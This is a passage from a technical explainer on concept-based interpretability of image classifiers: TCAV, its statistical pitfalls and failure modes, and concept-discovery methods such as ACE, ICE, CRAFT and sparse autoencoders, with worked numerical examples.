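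Users of the code also tend to run far fewer than 500 repetitions. The instructions from Kim and colleagues include a sample call with two random sets. Li describes an example from the same software that uses 10 random sets of 50 images each and no Bonferroni correction. In that example, "striped" and "zigzagged" pass the test for zebras and "dotted" fails. When a concept fails, the plotting function draws an asterisk in place of its bar, so the chart doesn't show whether the score was high but unstable or close to the random average.

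A less visible difference is in the gradient. According to the *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score* documentation page for PyTorch Concepts, a later software library, the official code differentiates the softmax cross-entropy loss, an error measure that classifiers commonly minimise in training. This loss rises when the class becomes less probable, so the code has to count negative products as positive sensitivities. *Gradient of activation arrays*, a programming forum post, quotes the line of code and the comment that explains the reversed sign.

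The loss depends on every class's probability. If *S*ⱼ is the sensitivity of class *j*'s logit and *p*ⱼ is that class's probability, the quantity whose sign the code records is

*S*ₖ − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*S*ⱼ

This is the class's own sensitivity minus the probability-weighted average sensitivity of all classes. Suppose a network considers "zebra" and "horse" each 50% likely, and a step along some CAV raises their logits at rates of 1 and 2. The paper's formula gives +1, so the image counts as positive, while the code's version gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it counts as negative. Both answers are reasonable, because the concept adds to the evidence for a zebra but makes "zebra" less likely overall.

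For a face attribute with a single yes-or-no logit, the two versions always have the same sign. Their signs can differ for a classifier that chooses among several age groups or expressions. With three or more classes, the code's version can also give scores between 0 and 1 at the layer just before a linear last layer, because the probabilities vary from image to image.

Later work has mostly kept the comparison with random concepts. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) uses Welch's *t*-test, which does not assume equal variance in the two groups, and requires a *p*-value below 0.01. It finds that the average score of random CAVs is often very close to 0.5. When it is, the reference values used in the TCAV paper and its code are nearly the same. The melanoma audit from 2026 uses 20 runs per concept and corrects for testing seven concepts. It also reports an effect size, the average score for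 the concept minus the average for random sets. In the example with an average of 0.52, the effect would be 0.02, which a reader could see is negligible.

### Relative CAVs

Related concepts often have similar CAVs. Suppose a layer has one activation for the amount of visible hair and another for its darkness, and that the average activations are (0, 0) for random images, (4, 1) for brown hair and (4, 3) for black hair. If we use each concept's difference from the random average as its direction, we get (4, 1) for brown and (4, 3) for black. Their cosine similarity is 0.92, because both mostly represent hair. A high TCAV score for "brown hair" could therefore mean only that the class responds to hair of any colour.

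A relative CAV avoids this by using one concept as the counterexample for the other. The researcher trains the classifier to separate images of brown hair from images of black hair, without random images. In the example, the difference is (4, 1) − (4, 3) = (0, −2), so the amount of hair cancels and only darkness remains. The same idea works with more than two concepts. To test stripes for zebras, Kim and colleagues use dotted and meshed textures together as the counterexamples for striped ones.

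The resulting scores are comparisons between concepts. With two concepts, reversing the comparison reverses the CAV, so a score of 0.9 for brown against black implies a score of 0.1 for black against brown, provided no sensitivity is exactly zero. A class that hardly responds to hair colour could produce the same pair of scores if its slight response is usually in the same direction. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including those on zebras and eye disease.

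### Findings on object classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and a later network from the same line, Inception V3. Both classify photographs into everyday classes such as "zebra" and "fire engine". Some results matched common sense. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

Other results pointed to social bias in the training pictures. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to a concept for a particular race. Neither network had labels for gender or race. The ping-pong result quantified a link that other researchers had already noticed by inspecting examples, so it is more credible than a new finding from TCAV alone would be.

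The apron result is harder to interpret. The direction called "female" may include long hair, makeup or clothing, depending on which pictures defined it. The score also covers only images of aprons. It shows that a small step along this direction usually raises the "apron" logit, but not whether the network would fail to recognize an apron on a man. A more direct test would compare pictures of men and women in the same apron. Higher "apron" logits for the women would support the claim that the network uses the wearer's apparent sex.

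Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine and found that "arms" was more important to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. An earlier visualisation, which used a quite different method, agrees with this. When researchers generated an image to excite a dumbbell detector, it showed an arm holding the dumbbell. The TCAV result suggests that a small concept set can be enough when the concept is visually distinctive, but 30 pictures may not be enough for a subtle property of faces.

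The concepts' influence also varied by layer. Stripes influenced the zebra logit in earlier layers, while the race concept had a stronger effect on "ping-pong ball" closer to the output. Kim and colleagues think scores near the output reflect a more direct influence on the prediction.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also reports how accurately the linear classifiers recognised each concept at each layer, using held-out pictures. Accuracy was high throughout the network for colours, but rose in the later layers for more abstract or complex concepts, such as objects and people. This fits the usual view that early layers of image networks detect edges and colours and later layers combine them. As with any probe, these accuracies give only a lower bound on what a layer encodes, and they cannot replace the sensitivity scores as evidence that the network uses a concept.

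In an appendix, Kim and colleagues describe a small experiment with adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network. They altered an image of noise and an ordinary picture of something other than a zebra so that the network classified them as zebras, with 100% and 99% confidence respectively. The changes to the ordinary picture were barely visible. In both cases the distribution of TCAV scores differed from that of real zebras. They suggest that unusual scores could warn of an attack, but acknowledge that this may not be a sufficient defence.

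### The eye disease classifier

The medical test of TCAV used a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness. The grades ran from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). Doctors grade these images by looking for signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, or scars from laser treatment. This case suits TCAV because the concepts exist independently of the network and an expert can say which of them should matter at each level.

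At level 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors associate with that level and low for a sign that is not diagnostic of it. At level 1, the results partly disagreed with medical practice. Microaneurysms had high scores, as expected, but so did a broader aneurysm concept that indicates a higher level and appears more often in level 2 images. The network also tended to grade level 1 images as level 2. A doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give this concept less weight at level 1.

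The scores are consistent with the errors, so an engineer would have a specific suspicion to follow up. But this evidence comes from one network and one doctor's reading, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether reducing the concept's influence improved the grading. Apart from the caption experiment, where they could estimate the right answer, their evidence for TCAV is mostly that its results agree with what people already believed about the classes.

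## When does a concept direction or a TCAV score mislead?

A TCAV score can be stable, statistically significant and in line with what experts expect, and still be wrong about the concept it is named after. The concept direction may mix the concept with something else, or hold for only one layer, one set of pictures or one part of the image. Since 2018, researchers have studied most of these problems in settings where they roughly knew the right answer, and have proposed fixes that work to varying degrees.

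### The best separator can point the wrong way

A linear classifier finds the direction that best separates two sets of pictures, but TCAV needs the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears. These directions can differ because a classifier will also use activations unrelated to the concept if they help it cancel noise.

Take a layer with two units. Unit 1 rises by 1 when a picture shows visible teeth, but it also varies with the lighting. Unit 2 varies with the lighting by the same amount and does not respond to teeth. Six pictures might have these activations:

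| Lighting | No teeth | Visible teeth |
|---|---|---|
| Dim | (−2, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| Medium | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Bright | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |

Unit 1 has values of −2, 0 and 2 without teeth and −1, 1 and 3 with them, so no threshold on unit 1 alone separates the two groups. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels the effect of lighting and leaves 0 without teeth and 1 with them. A linear support vector machine therefore learns weights proportional to (1, −1), and scaling them to length 1 gives the CAV (0.71, −0.71). However, teeth change only unit 1, so the direction of their effect on the activations is (1, 0).

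Now suppose the "smiling" logit equals unit 2. Adding teeth to a picture does not change unit 2, so the true effect is 0. The gradient is (0, 1), and its dot product with the CAV is −0.71, so every picture has a negative sensitivity and the TCAV score is 0. A reader would wrongly conclude that teeth always lower the "smiling" logit. Rerunning the test with new random pictures would not expose the error, because lighting affects both units in the same way every time.

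Haufe and colleagues described this problem for brain-imaging data in 2014. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, apply their analysis to CAVs. They call the classifier's weights a filter and the direction in which the concept changes the activations a pattern. To estimate the pattern, they reverse the regression and predict each activation from the concept label. With yes-or-no labels, this gives the same difference of averages that Visual-TCAV uses:

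pattern CAV = average activations with the concept − average activations without it

In the table, the averages are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the pattern CAV is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is correctly 0.

Differences in scale between units also make a filter point away from the direction in which the concept acts. Suppose a concept raises two units equally and the classifier weights them equally, so that both directions are (1, 1). If the first unit's activations were ten times as large, the concept would act along (10, 1). Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights would then give that unit a tenth of its old weight, so the filter would be (0.1, 1). The cosine similarity between the two directions would fall from 1 to 0.20. Rescaling the units before training prevents this, but Pahde and colleagues note that people who train CAVs often skip that step.

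To measure the error in real networks, the researchers needed pictures for which they knew the true direction. They put timestamps on photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of children's hands and swapped parts of computer-generated birds. Each picture had a twin without the concept, and the difference between the twins' activations served as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, pattern CAVs were closer to the true direction than filters were, but filters were better at telling which pictures contained the concept. Anyone who picks the direction with the highest classification accuracy may therefore pick the worse one for TCAV.

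Pahde and colleagues also used the birds to test the TCAV scores themselves. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as the beak or the wings, and all other parts were random, so a network could only succeed by using the defining part. They measured how far the TCAV scores for these parts were from 0.5. Pattern CAVs reached the maximum distance in all three networks tested, while filters fell short in two of them. But this measure treats a score of 0 as favourably as a score of 1, even though 0 would mean that a part counts against the class it defines. The paper's sensitivity maps suggest that the pattern CAVs had the right sign, at least in the examples shown.

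The gain was less consistent when they used CAVs to make networks ignore the timestamp. In VGG16, the timestamp originally received 62% of the relevance in a pixel attribution. Correcting the network with a pattern CAV cut this to 26%, while using a support vector machine's filter cut it only to 55%. In the two other networks, neither kind of CAV lowered the share by more than three percentage points.

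Pattern CAVs can also mislead, because they mix in concepts that are correlated with the intended one. Suppose unit 1 responds to glasses and unit 2 to age, and the people with glasses in the concept set are older, so that unit 1 averages 1 higher for them and unit 2 averages 0.5 higher. The difference of averages is (1, 0.5), which mixes age into the "glasses" direction. A classifier can separate the pictures using unit 1 alone, and if the two groups' ages overlap, its filter may settle close to (1, 0), which is a better direction for glasses. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

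It is also unclear how often the choice of CAV method matters in ordinary use. Wenkmann and Garreau report that different ways of computing CAVs gave very similar directions in their experiments. A researcher can check this for a particular network by computing both kinds of CAV and comparing the scores.

### Layers can disagree

A user usually wants to know whether a network responds to a concept, but a CAV belongs to a single layer. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues asked whether CAVs from two layers can ever be equivalent. Let *f* be the part of the network that turns the earlier layer's activations *a* into the later layer's. The CAVs *v*₁ and *v*₂ are consistent if, for every picture,

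*f*(*a* + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*) + *v*₂

Networks almost never satisfy this. Many contain a step that replaces negative numbers with 0. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output of this step from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 leaves the output at 0. No single *v*₂ can match both changes. The paper proves that consistency requires *f* to be linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with each step along *v*₁. In a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the researchers could not find a consistent pair for "striped" even when they optimised the second direction for consistency. The ordinary CAVs were still more consistent with each other than random ones, so they had something in common.

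To test how this affects TCAV, the researchers created Elements, a dataset of generated images in which they control the colour, shape and texture of every object and choose which properties define a class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although linear classifiers recognised crosses with more than 93% accuracy in both. In the ResNet-50, stripes seemed to matter for tigers and leopards near the end of the network but not in earlier layers.

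Nicolson and colleagues also measured how common such disagreements are. Their consistency measure is 1 when every layer's score falls on the same side of the score for random CAVs, and 0 when the layers split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of classes and concepts in the ResNet-50. But in 23% of the results for Elements and 14% of those for the ResNet-50, it was 0.5 or lower, so at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

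They recommend testing several layers. If the scores disagree, one layer's score can't support a claim about the whole network, especially if the researcher chose that layer after seeing the results. The scores may all still be correct, because different layers may represent different aspects of stripes.

### One direction can carry several concepts

Nicolson and colleagues also used Elements to study entanglement. They trained one network on images in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second network's training images, only triangles were red, though they could also be other colours. In the third network's, red and triangles always occurred together. The cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs was not positive in the first network, slightly positive in the second and close to 1, the maximum, in the third.

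Concepts that exclude each other were entangled too. An object in Elements has only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours often had negative similarities. Moving along the "red" CAV therefore also means moving away from blue and green, so a high TCAV score for red may partly reflect that blue lowers the network's output for the class.

The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles. In the first network, only those two concepts had high TCAV scores across several layers, but in the second, "red" also scored high. The researchers call the score for "red" misleading, because the second network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set and so probably didn't use colour.

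That argument has a gap. A network that treated red as a sign of a triangle would still classify every striped triangle correctly, because red never counts against a triangle in these images. A picture with a striped red square and no triangle would be more informative. If the network called it a striped triangle, the high score for red would be correct. The experiment clearly shows that the CAVs became entangled, but it leaves some doubt about whether the score was false.

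The proposed check is to compute the cosine similarity between every pair of CAVs and compare the results with what one would expect. The researchers tried this with 12 medical concepts on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random skin images as counterexamples, the linear classifiers for these concepts were only 50–65% accurate. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the similarities no longer made sense. "Regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. This is probably because the two concepts shared counterexamples, so both CAVs pointed away from the same images. With random counterexamples, the odd similarities disappeared.

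The TCAV scores themselves looked sound. Irregular features had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers whichever counterexamples the researchers used. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores. This weakens the case for validating TCAV by checking that its results look sensible, as Kim and colleagues partly did for their eye disease classifier.

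### A direction can depend on position

When a researcher joins a layer's activations into one long vector, the CAV has separate components for each position in the image. Nicolson and colleagues use the length of the CAV's components at each position to measure how much that position contributes. For example, a layer might have only a left and a right position, with two channels at each. If the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) on the left and (0, 0) on the right, the lengths are 1 and 0, and the gradient on the right has no effect on the TCAV score.

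A concept direction can mislead when its examples share a layout, because a CAV labelled "stripes" may represent "stripes on the left". Concept sets with stripes only on the left gave CAVs concentrated on the left. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left had a high score, while the CAV for stripes on the right often scored no better than random CAVs. Researchers can build such pairs deliberately to test whether a network treats a concept differently in different places.

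In the melanoma example, the CAV for "dark borders" was concentrated at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made the linear classifiers more accurate and the TCAV scores significant in more layers, though the CAV remained somewhat lopsided. Averaging the activations over all positions removes the dependence on position but discards information about where the concept appears. Face datasets usually centre the face, so a CAV for teeth will normally depend on position, which does little harm unless the CAV is applied to pictures with a different crop.

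### The random pictures move the score

Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user could get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, only because the counterexamples changed. Using larger random sets of counterexamples often doesn't prevent this, because some pictures have sensitivities close to zero.

These borderline pictures tend to change sign together because they all depend on the same CAV. If 50 of 100 zebra pictures are clearly positive, 10 are clearly negative and 40 are borderline, a tiny shift in the CAV could move the score from 0.5 to 0.9. Adding more zebra pictures would not help if the same share were borderline.

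Averaging TCAV scores over several runs makes the result more stable. When Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random images into more and more subsets and trained a CAV on each, the average score varied less, as theory predicts. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation falls to about 0.06 for an average over 10 runs and 0.02 for an average over 100.

For TCAV scores, they recommend many runs, each with a modest number of random images. For uses that need the direction itself, such as correcting a network, they recommend one large random set and the difference of averages, which earlier work found to be about 46 times as fast to calculate as logistic regression. They add that the right numbers of runs and images vary with the network, layer and software, so researchers have to check them for each new setting.

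Every run uses the same concept images, so more runs can't show how much the score depends on them. A researcher could test this by also varying the concept images, for instance by leaving out a different fifth of them in each run.

### Some concepts have no single direction

All of this assumes that images with the concept lie on one side of a flat boundary. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that networks have no reason to arrange concepts this way, because nobody trains them on concept labels. They give the example of a network that classifies tigers, zebras, lions and cows. We can place the four animals at the corners of a square:

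| Animal | Activations | Stripes? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | Yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | No |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | No |

The network can pick out each animal with a weighted sum of the two activations. For tigers it can add them, and for lions it can subtract the second from the first. But no straight line separates the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the unstriped ones (lions and cows). The best line gets three of the four animals right. A pattern CAV doesn't help either, because both groups average (0, 0), so the difference between their averages is zero and has no direction.

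Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They measure how close a picture's activations *h* are to those of the examples and compute

density(*h*) = average closeness to concept images − average closeness to counterexamples

If closeness is exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between two points, the density is about 0.48 at the tiger and zebra corners and −0.48 at the other two. The concept activation region (CAR) is roughly where the density is positive. In practice, a support vector classifier with a curved boundary draws the region, which avoids comparing a point with every example.

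They tested regions on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The regions detected concepts in new examples more accurately than flat boundaries did, especially in deep layers. Those layers usually have fewer dimensions, which makes it harder to separate two sets of examples with a flat boundary.

TCAR, the score for a region, is the share of a class's images that fall inside that region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR and TCAV with the share of each class's images that show the concept. The correlations for TCAR were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. They conclude that TCAR is more faithful than TCAV to the association between classes and concepts.

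This comparison favors TCAR, because TCAR estimates the benchmark quantity itself. TCAV depends on the class's logit, whereas the TCAR score would not change if every layer after the chosen one were replaced. A high TCAR score is therefore evidence that the chosen layer encodes the concept, but not that the network uses it. An appendix to the paper extends activation vectors to curved boundaries, and that version does depend on the network's output.

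A network can encode a concept without having learned much about what the concept describes. In one of the paper's applications, a network trained to predict deaths from prostate cancer encoded the grades that doctors use to describe how likely the cancer is to spread, and classifiers recognised the grades with 90–100% accuracy. Doctors compute the grade from two scores that the network receives as inputs, so its activations could contain the grade even if the network had learned little about the disease. The paper nevertheless treats the result as the network discovering the grading system.

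### A different image collection can change the explanation

The choice of concept images matters a great deal. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two labelled image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, a classifier of scenes such as bedrooms and hockey arenas. They trained CAVs for 32 concepts that were common enough in the two collections combined.

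The linear classifiers worked well with both collections. Given one picture with the concept and one without, they ranked the picture with the concept higher about 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. Yet the two collections' CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". By comparison, two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.05 of zero.

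Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the two collections give different results because their contents differ. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Noise cancellation could also contribute, because a classifier uses any unrelated activations that help it in a particular collection. If it does, pattern CAVs from the two collections should agree better than filters do.

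The choice of concept dataset affected other concept methods too. In a simple method that predicts the network's answer from concept labels, the top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but toys and roads with Pascal. Network Dissection, which labels single units, gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on the dataset. It labelled one of them a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using concept images that resemble the network's training data, although this does not guarantee a correct explanation.

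They also question explanations that use concepts harder to recognise than the class itself. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". If a network can't reliably recognise toilets, they argue, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by their toilets. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because several unreliable clues can together give a reliable answer. They also measured difficulty with features from a different network than the one they were explaining.

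Finally, people can take in only a limited number of concepts. In a study with 125 participants, the share of relevant concepts that people recognised in an image fell from 72% when the explanation used 8 concepts to 57% when it used 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32. With 8 concepts, they predicted the network's answer correctly 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw example images instead. Accuracy varied so much between participants that this difference means little. The explanations were weighted lists of concepts, so the exact limits may not apply to a chart of TCAV scores.

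Someone can also deliberately change the explanation by tampering with the example images. Brown and Kvinge study this kind of attack in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021).

### What a careful TCAV report should contain

A reader can judge a TCAV result only if the report gives more than the score and its *p*-value. At a minimum, it should include:

- the number and source of the concept images and counterexamples, with samples of both
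- the method used to compute the CAV, whether the researcher rescaled the activations, and the score from a pattern CAV if the main result uses a filter
- the classifier's accuracy on new images at each layer, since a CAV from a classifier that barely beats guessing has no clear meaning
- cosine similarities with related and opposite concepts
- a map of the CAV's length at each position, if the layer keeps positions separate
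- scores for all the layers tested, including those that were not significant
- the number of runs, the spread of the scores, the average for random CAVs and the correction for multiple tests
- a repeat with concept images from a second source.

For example, a report on a "smiling" classifier might give an average score of 0.82 for "visible teeth" over 50 runs, compared with 0.51 for random CAVs, and similar scores in four of five layers. It might also list a cosine similarity of 0.6 between the CAVs for "visible teeth" and "open mouth". With CAVs this similar, the classifier may be responding to the open mouth instead of the teeth, and the score alone would not reveal this. To separate the two concepts, the researcher could train a relative CAV on open mouths with and without visible teeth. A more direct test would be to edit the teeth out of some photographs, leave the mouths open, and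 see whether the "smiling" logit falls.

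## How are concepts discovered without labels?

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has already thought of, so it would miss a "smiling" classifier's reliance on raised cheeks if nobody collected pictures of them. Concept discovery methods instead take the activations that a layer produces for many pictures and look for a small set of directions that can rebuild those activations when added together in the right amounts. They then estimate how much each direction affects the output. Finally, a person or a language model looks at the pictures that match a direction most strongly and names the direction.

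### Clustering image patches

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method of this kind, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation). ACE explains one class of a trained classifier at a time. The paper tests it on Inception V3, using 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

ACE begins with 50 training pictures of the class. A simple algorithm divides each picture into patches of similar colour three separate times, first into 15 patches, then 50, then 80. This gives about 7,250 patches for the class. Large patches can hold an object or one of its parts, while small ones mostly hold texture. ACE resizes each patch to fit the network's input, fills any empty area with grey and records the activations in a late layer. It treats patches with similar activations as similar.

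An algorithm called *k*-means then sorts the patches into 25 clusters. It assigns every patch to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats these two steps until the clusters barely change. ACE keeps only the 40 patches closest to each centre, because the outer ones are often meaningless or belong to a rarer concept. It also drops clusters that come from very few pictures, such as a type of grass that appears in one photograph. This leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250 patches. TCAV then uses each remaining cluster as a set of concept images, and its scores rank the clusters by importance.

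Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the clusters made sense to people by showing 30 participants six images at a time and asking which one did not belong. Participants chose correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. In a second test, they distinguished four patches of one concept from four random patches of the same class 95.6% of the time. The clusters are clearly coherent, though ACE had already discarded the patches that fitted them worst. Neither test shows whether the network uses the concepts.

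Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the network uses the discovered concepts. They took 1,000 new pictures, assigned each patch to its nearest concept, and added or removed concepts in order of importance. The network reached roughly 80% of its original accuracy when shown only the top five concepts, and misclassified more than 80% of the pictures it had previously got right when those concepts were removed. This is better evidence of use than a TCAV score because it comes from changing the pictures. But the most important concepts may also cover much of the picture, so the network could fail partly because little of the object is left.

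In another experiment, the researchers pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank background. For 20 classes, including zebras, the network chose the right class more than 80% of the time, while random guessing would be right once in a thousand times. The network could evidently recognize a zebra from pieces of its skin without seeing the whole animal.

ACE also found a concept that a user might not have thought to test. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 basketball training pictures the researchers checked, 48 contained a jersey.

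The method has several weaknesses. It sometimes returns near-duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea. It can only find concepts that occupy a group of pixels, so it misses properties like age that are spread over the whole face. Each patch also belongs to only one cluster, so a patch showing a smiling mouth with lipstick can count as an example of smiling or of lipstick, but not both.

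### Factorising the activations

Matrix factorisation removes this last restriction by describing each picture as a mixture of concepts. Suppose a layer has three activations and we record them for three pictures:

| Picture | Activations | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| 3 | (2, 2, 3) | (2, 3) |

The first two activations always rise together, so two concepts are enough to rebuild all three rows: *v*₁ = (1, 1, 0) and *v*₂ = (0, 0, 1). Each picture's code lists how much of each concept it contains. Picture 3 has the code (2, 3), because 2 × (1, 1, 0) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) = (2, 2, 3). If *A* is the table of activations, *U* the table of codes and *V* the matrix with the concepts as its columns, then

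*A* = *UV*ᵀ

Real activations never fit this exactly, so an algorithm looks for the *U* and *V* that make the squared error small. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in *U* or *V*, so concepts can only add to a picture, not cancel each other. This tends to produce recognisable parts.

On the same table, *k*-means with two clusters does best by leaving Picture 1 on its own and grouping Pictures 2 and 3 around the centre (1, 1, 3). It cannot record that Picture 3 contains both concepts. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation as possible. Without first subtracting the average activations, it would give approximately (0.47, 0.47, 0.75) and (0.53, 0.53, −0.66). These directions also rebuild the table perfectly, but each mixes the two concepts.

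*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) used factorisation to improve on ACE. Its method, ICE, replaces patches with the activations at each position of a late layer. Each position is a separate row of the table, so a layer with a 7 by 7 grid contributes 49 rows per picture. Because the concepts can be turned back into activations, the researchers fed the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network and counted how often its answer stayed the same. PCA preserved the answers best, NMF came close and clustering did worst.

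Zhang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 157 people. Each participant saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The table shows how often participants were right in each of the three settings.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
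| Inception V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

People recognised NMF's concepts far more often than PCA's. NMF's advantage over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception V3, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's concepts are at least as easy to interpret as those from clustering. All these averages are somewhat inflated because they exclude participants who scored below 20%.

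### CRAFT and Sobol importance

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF, but applies it to random rectangular crops of the pictures. Many networks are trained on crops, so they are more likely to process crops normally than ACE's patches on a grey background. *CRAFT* uses pictures that the network assigned to the class, rightly or wrongly, because it aims to explain the network's behaviour and not the labels. It averages each crop's activations over all positions before factorising.

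They say that ICE, by contrast, treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This seems overstated, because ICE's formula uses the same concept directions at every position.

Some of the resulting concepts are hard to understand. Networks bring pictures of the same class closer together from layer to layer, so several concepts may have merged into one by the last layers. CRAFT breaks an unclear concept into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. A user can apply this step recursively to any sub-concept that is still unclear.

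To measure importance, CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which come from the statistical study of how a model's inputs affect its output. It multiplies each concept's code by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and records how the logit varies. The index for concept *i* is

*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*y* | all masks except *m*ᵢ)] / Var(*y*)

where *y* is the logit and E stands for the average. In words, we hold the other masks fixed, let *m*ᵢ vary, measure how much the logit moves, average this over many settings of the other masks, and divide by the logit's total variance.

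In the example above, suppose the logit is the sum of the three activations. Picture 3 then has a logit of 7, with the first concept contributing 4 and the second contributing 3. With masks, the logit becomes 4*m*₁ + 3*m*₂. The variance due to each concept is proportional to the square of its contribution, so the indices are 16/25 = 0.64 and 9/25 = 0.36.

Unlike the gradients in TCAV, these indices reflect large changes to a concept as well as tiny ones. When two concepts only matter in combination, each one's index includes the interaction, so the indices can add up to more than 1. The indices also don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the class's logit. If the second concept lowered the logit by 3 instead of raising it, its index would still be 0.36.

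In one of the paper's examples, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". CRAFT traced the error to two concepts, which the researchers call "dirt" and "ski pants". Both are common in pictures of people shovelling snow or earth.

Fel and colleagues report that CRAFT significantly helped people predict a network's answers in two of three scenarios. Geng and colleagues later found no benefit from CRAFT on similar tasks, so it remains uncertain how useful CRAFT is in practice.

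### Sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far are used to find a few dozen concepts in one class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn thousands from a whole collection of images, often many more than the number of activations in the layer. This is possible because a single image contains only a few of these concepts. The idea also fits the finding that single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things.

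An SAE is a small network trained on the activations *x* of the network under study. Its encoder computes a code *z*, and its decoder uses the code to rebuild the activations:

*z* = σ(*W*(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Here *W* is a matrix of learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. Each column of *D* is a dictionary vector, a candidate concept direction. Each entry of *z*, called a latent, shows how strongly its dictionary vector is present. The sparsity rule σ sets most latents to zero.

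The simplest version sets negative latents to zero and adds a penalty for the rest, so that training minimises

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ|*z*ᵢ|

A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. TopK, a more recent rule, drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest latents for each input. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) list BatchTopK among the current designs in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. It applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs instead of to each one. Suppose *K* is 2 and two pictures have the latents (5, 4, 1) and (3, 0.5, 0.2) before the limit applies. TopK keeps two from each picture. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all six, so the first picture gets three active latents and the second gets one, which makes sense if the first picture has more in it.

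The earlier example also works as a tiny SAE if *b* is zero, the dictionary vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the encoder averages the first two activations for one latent and copies the third for the other. Picture 3 then has latents 2 and 3, which reconstruct its activations (2, 2, 3) exactly. With *K* = 1, TopK keeps only the 3, so the reconstruction becomes (0, 0, 3) and the squared error is 2² + 2² = 8. Training reduces errors like this by moving the dictionary vectors towards patterns that occur often and account for much of the activations at once.

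### One family of methods

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that clustering, factorisation and sparse autoencoders are all forms of one older problem, dictionary learning. Each method chooses *U* and *V* to minimise

‖*A* − *UV*ᵀ‖²

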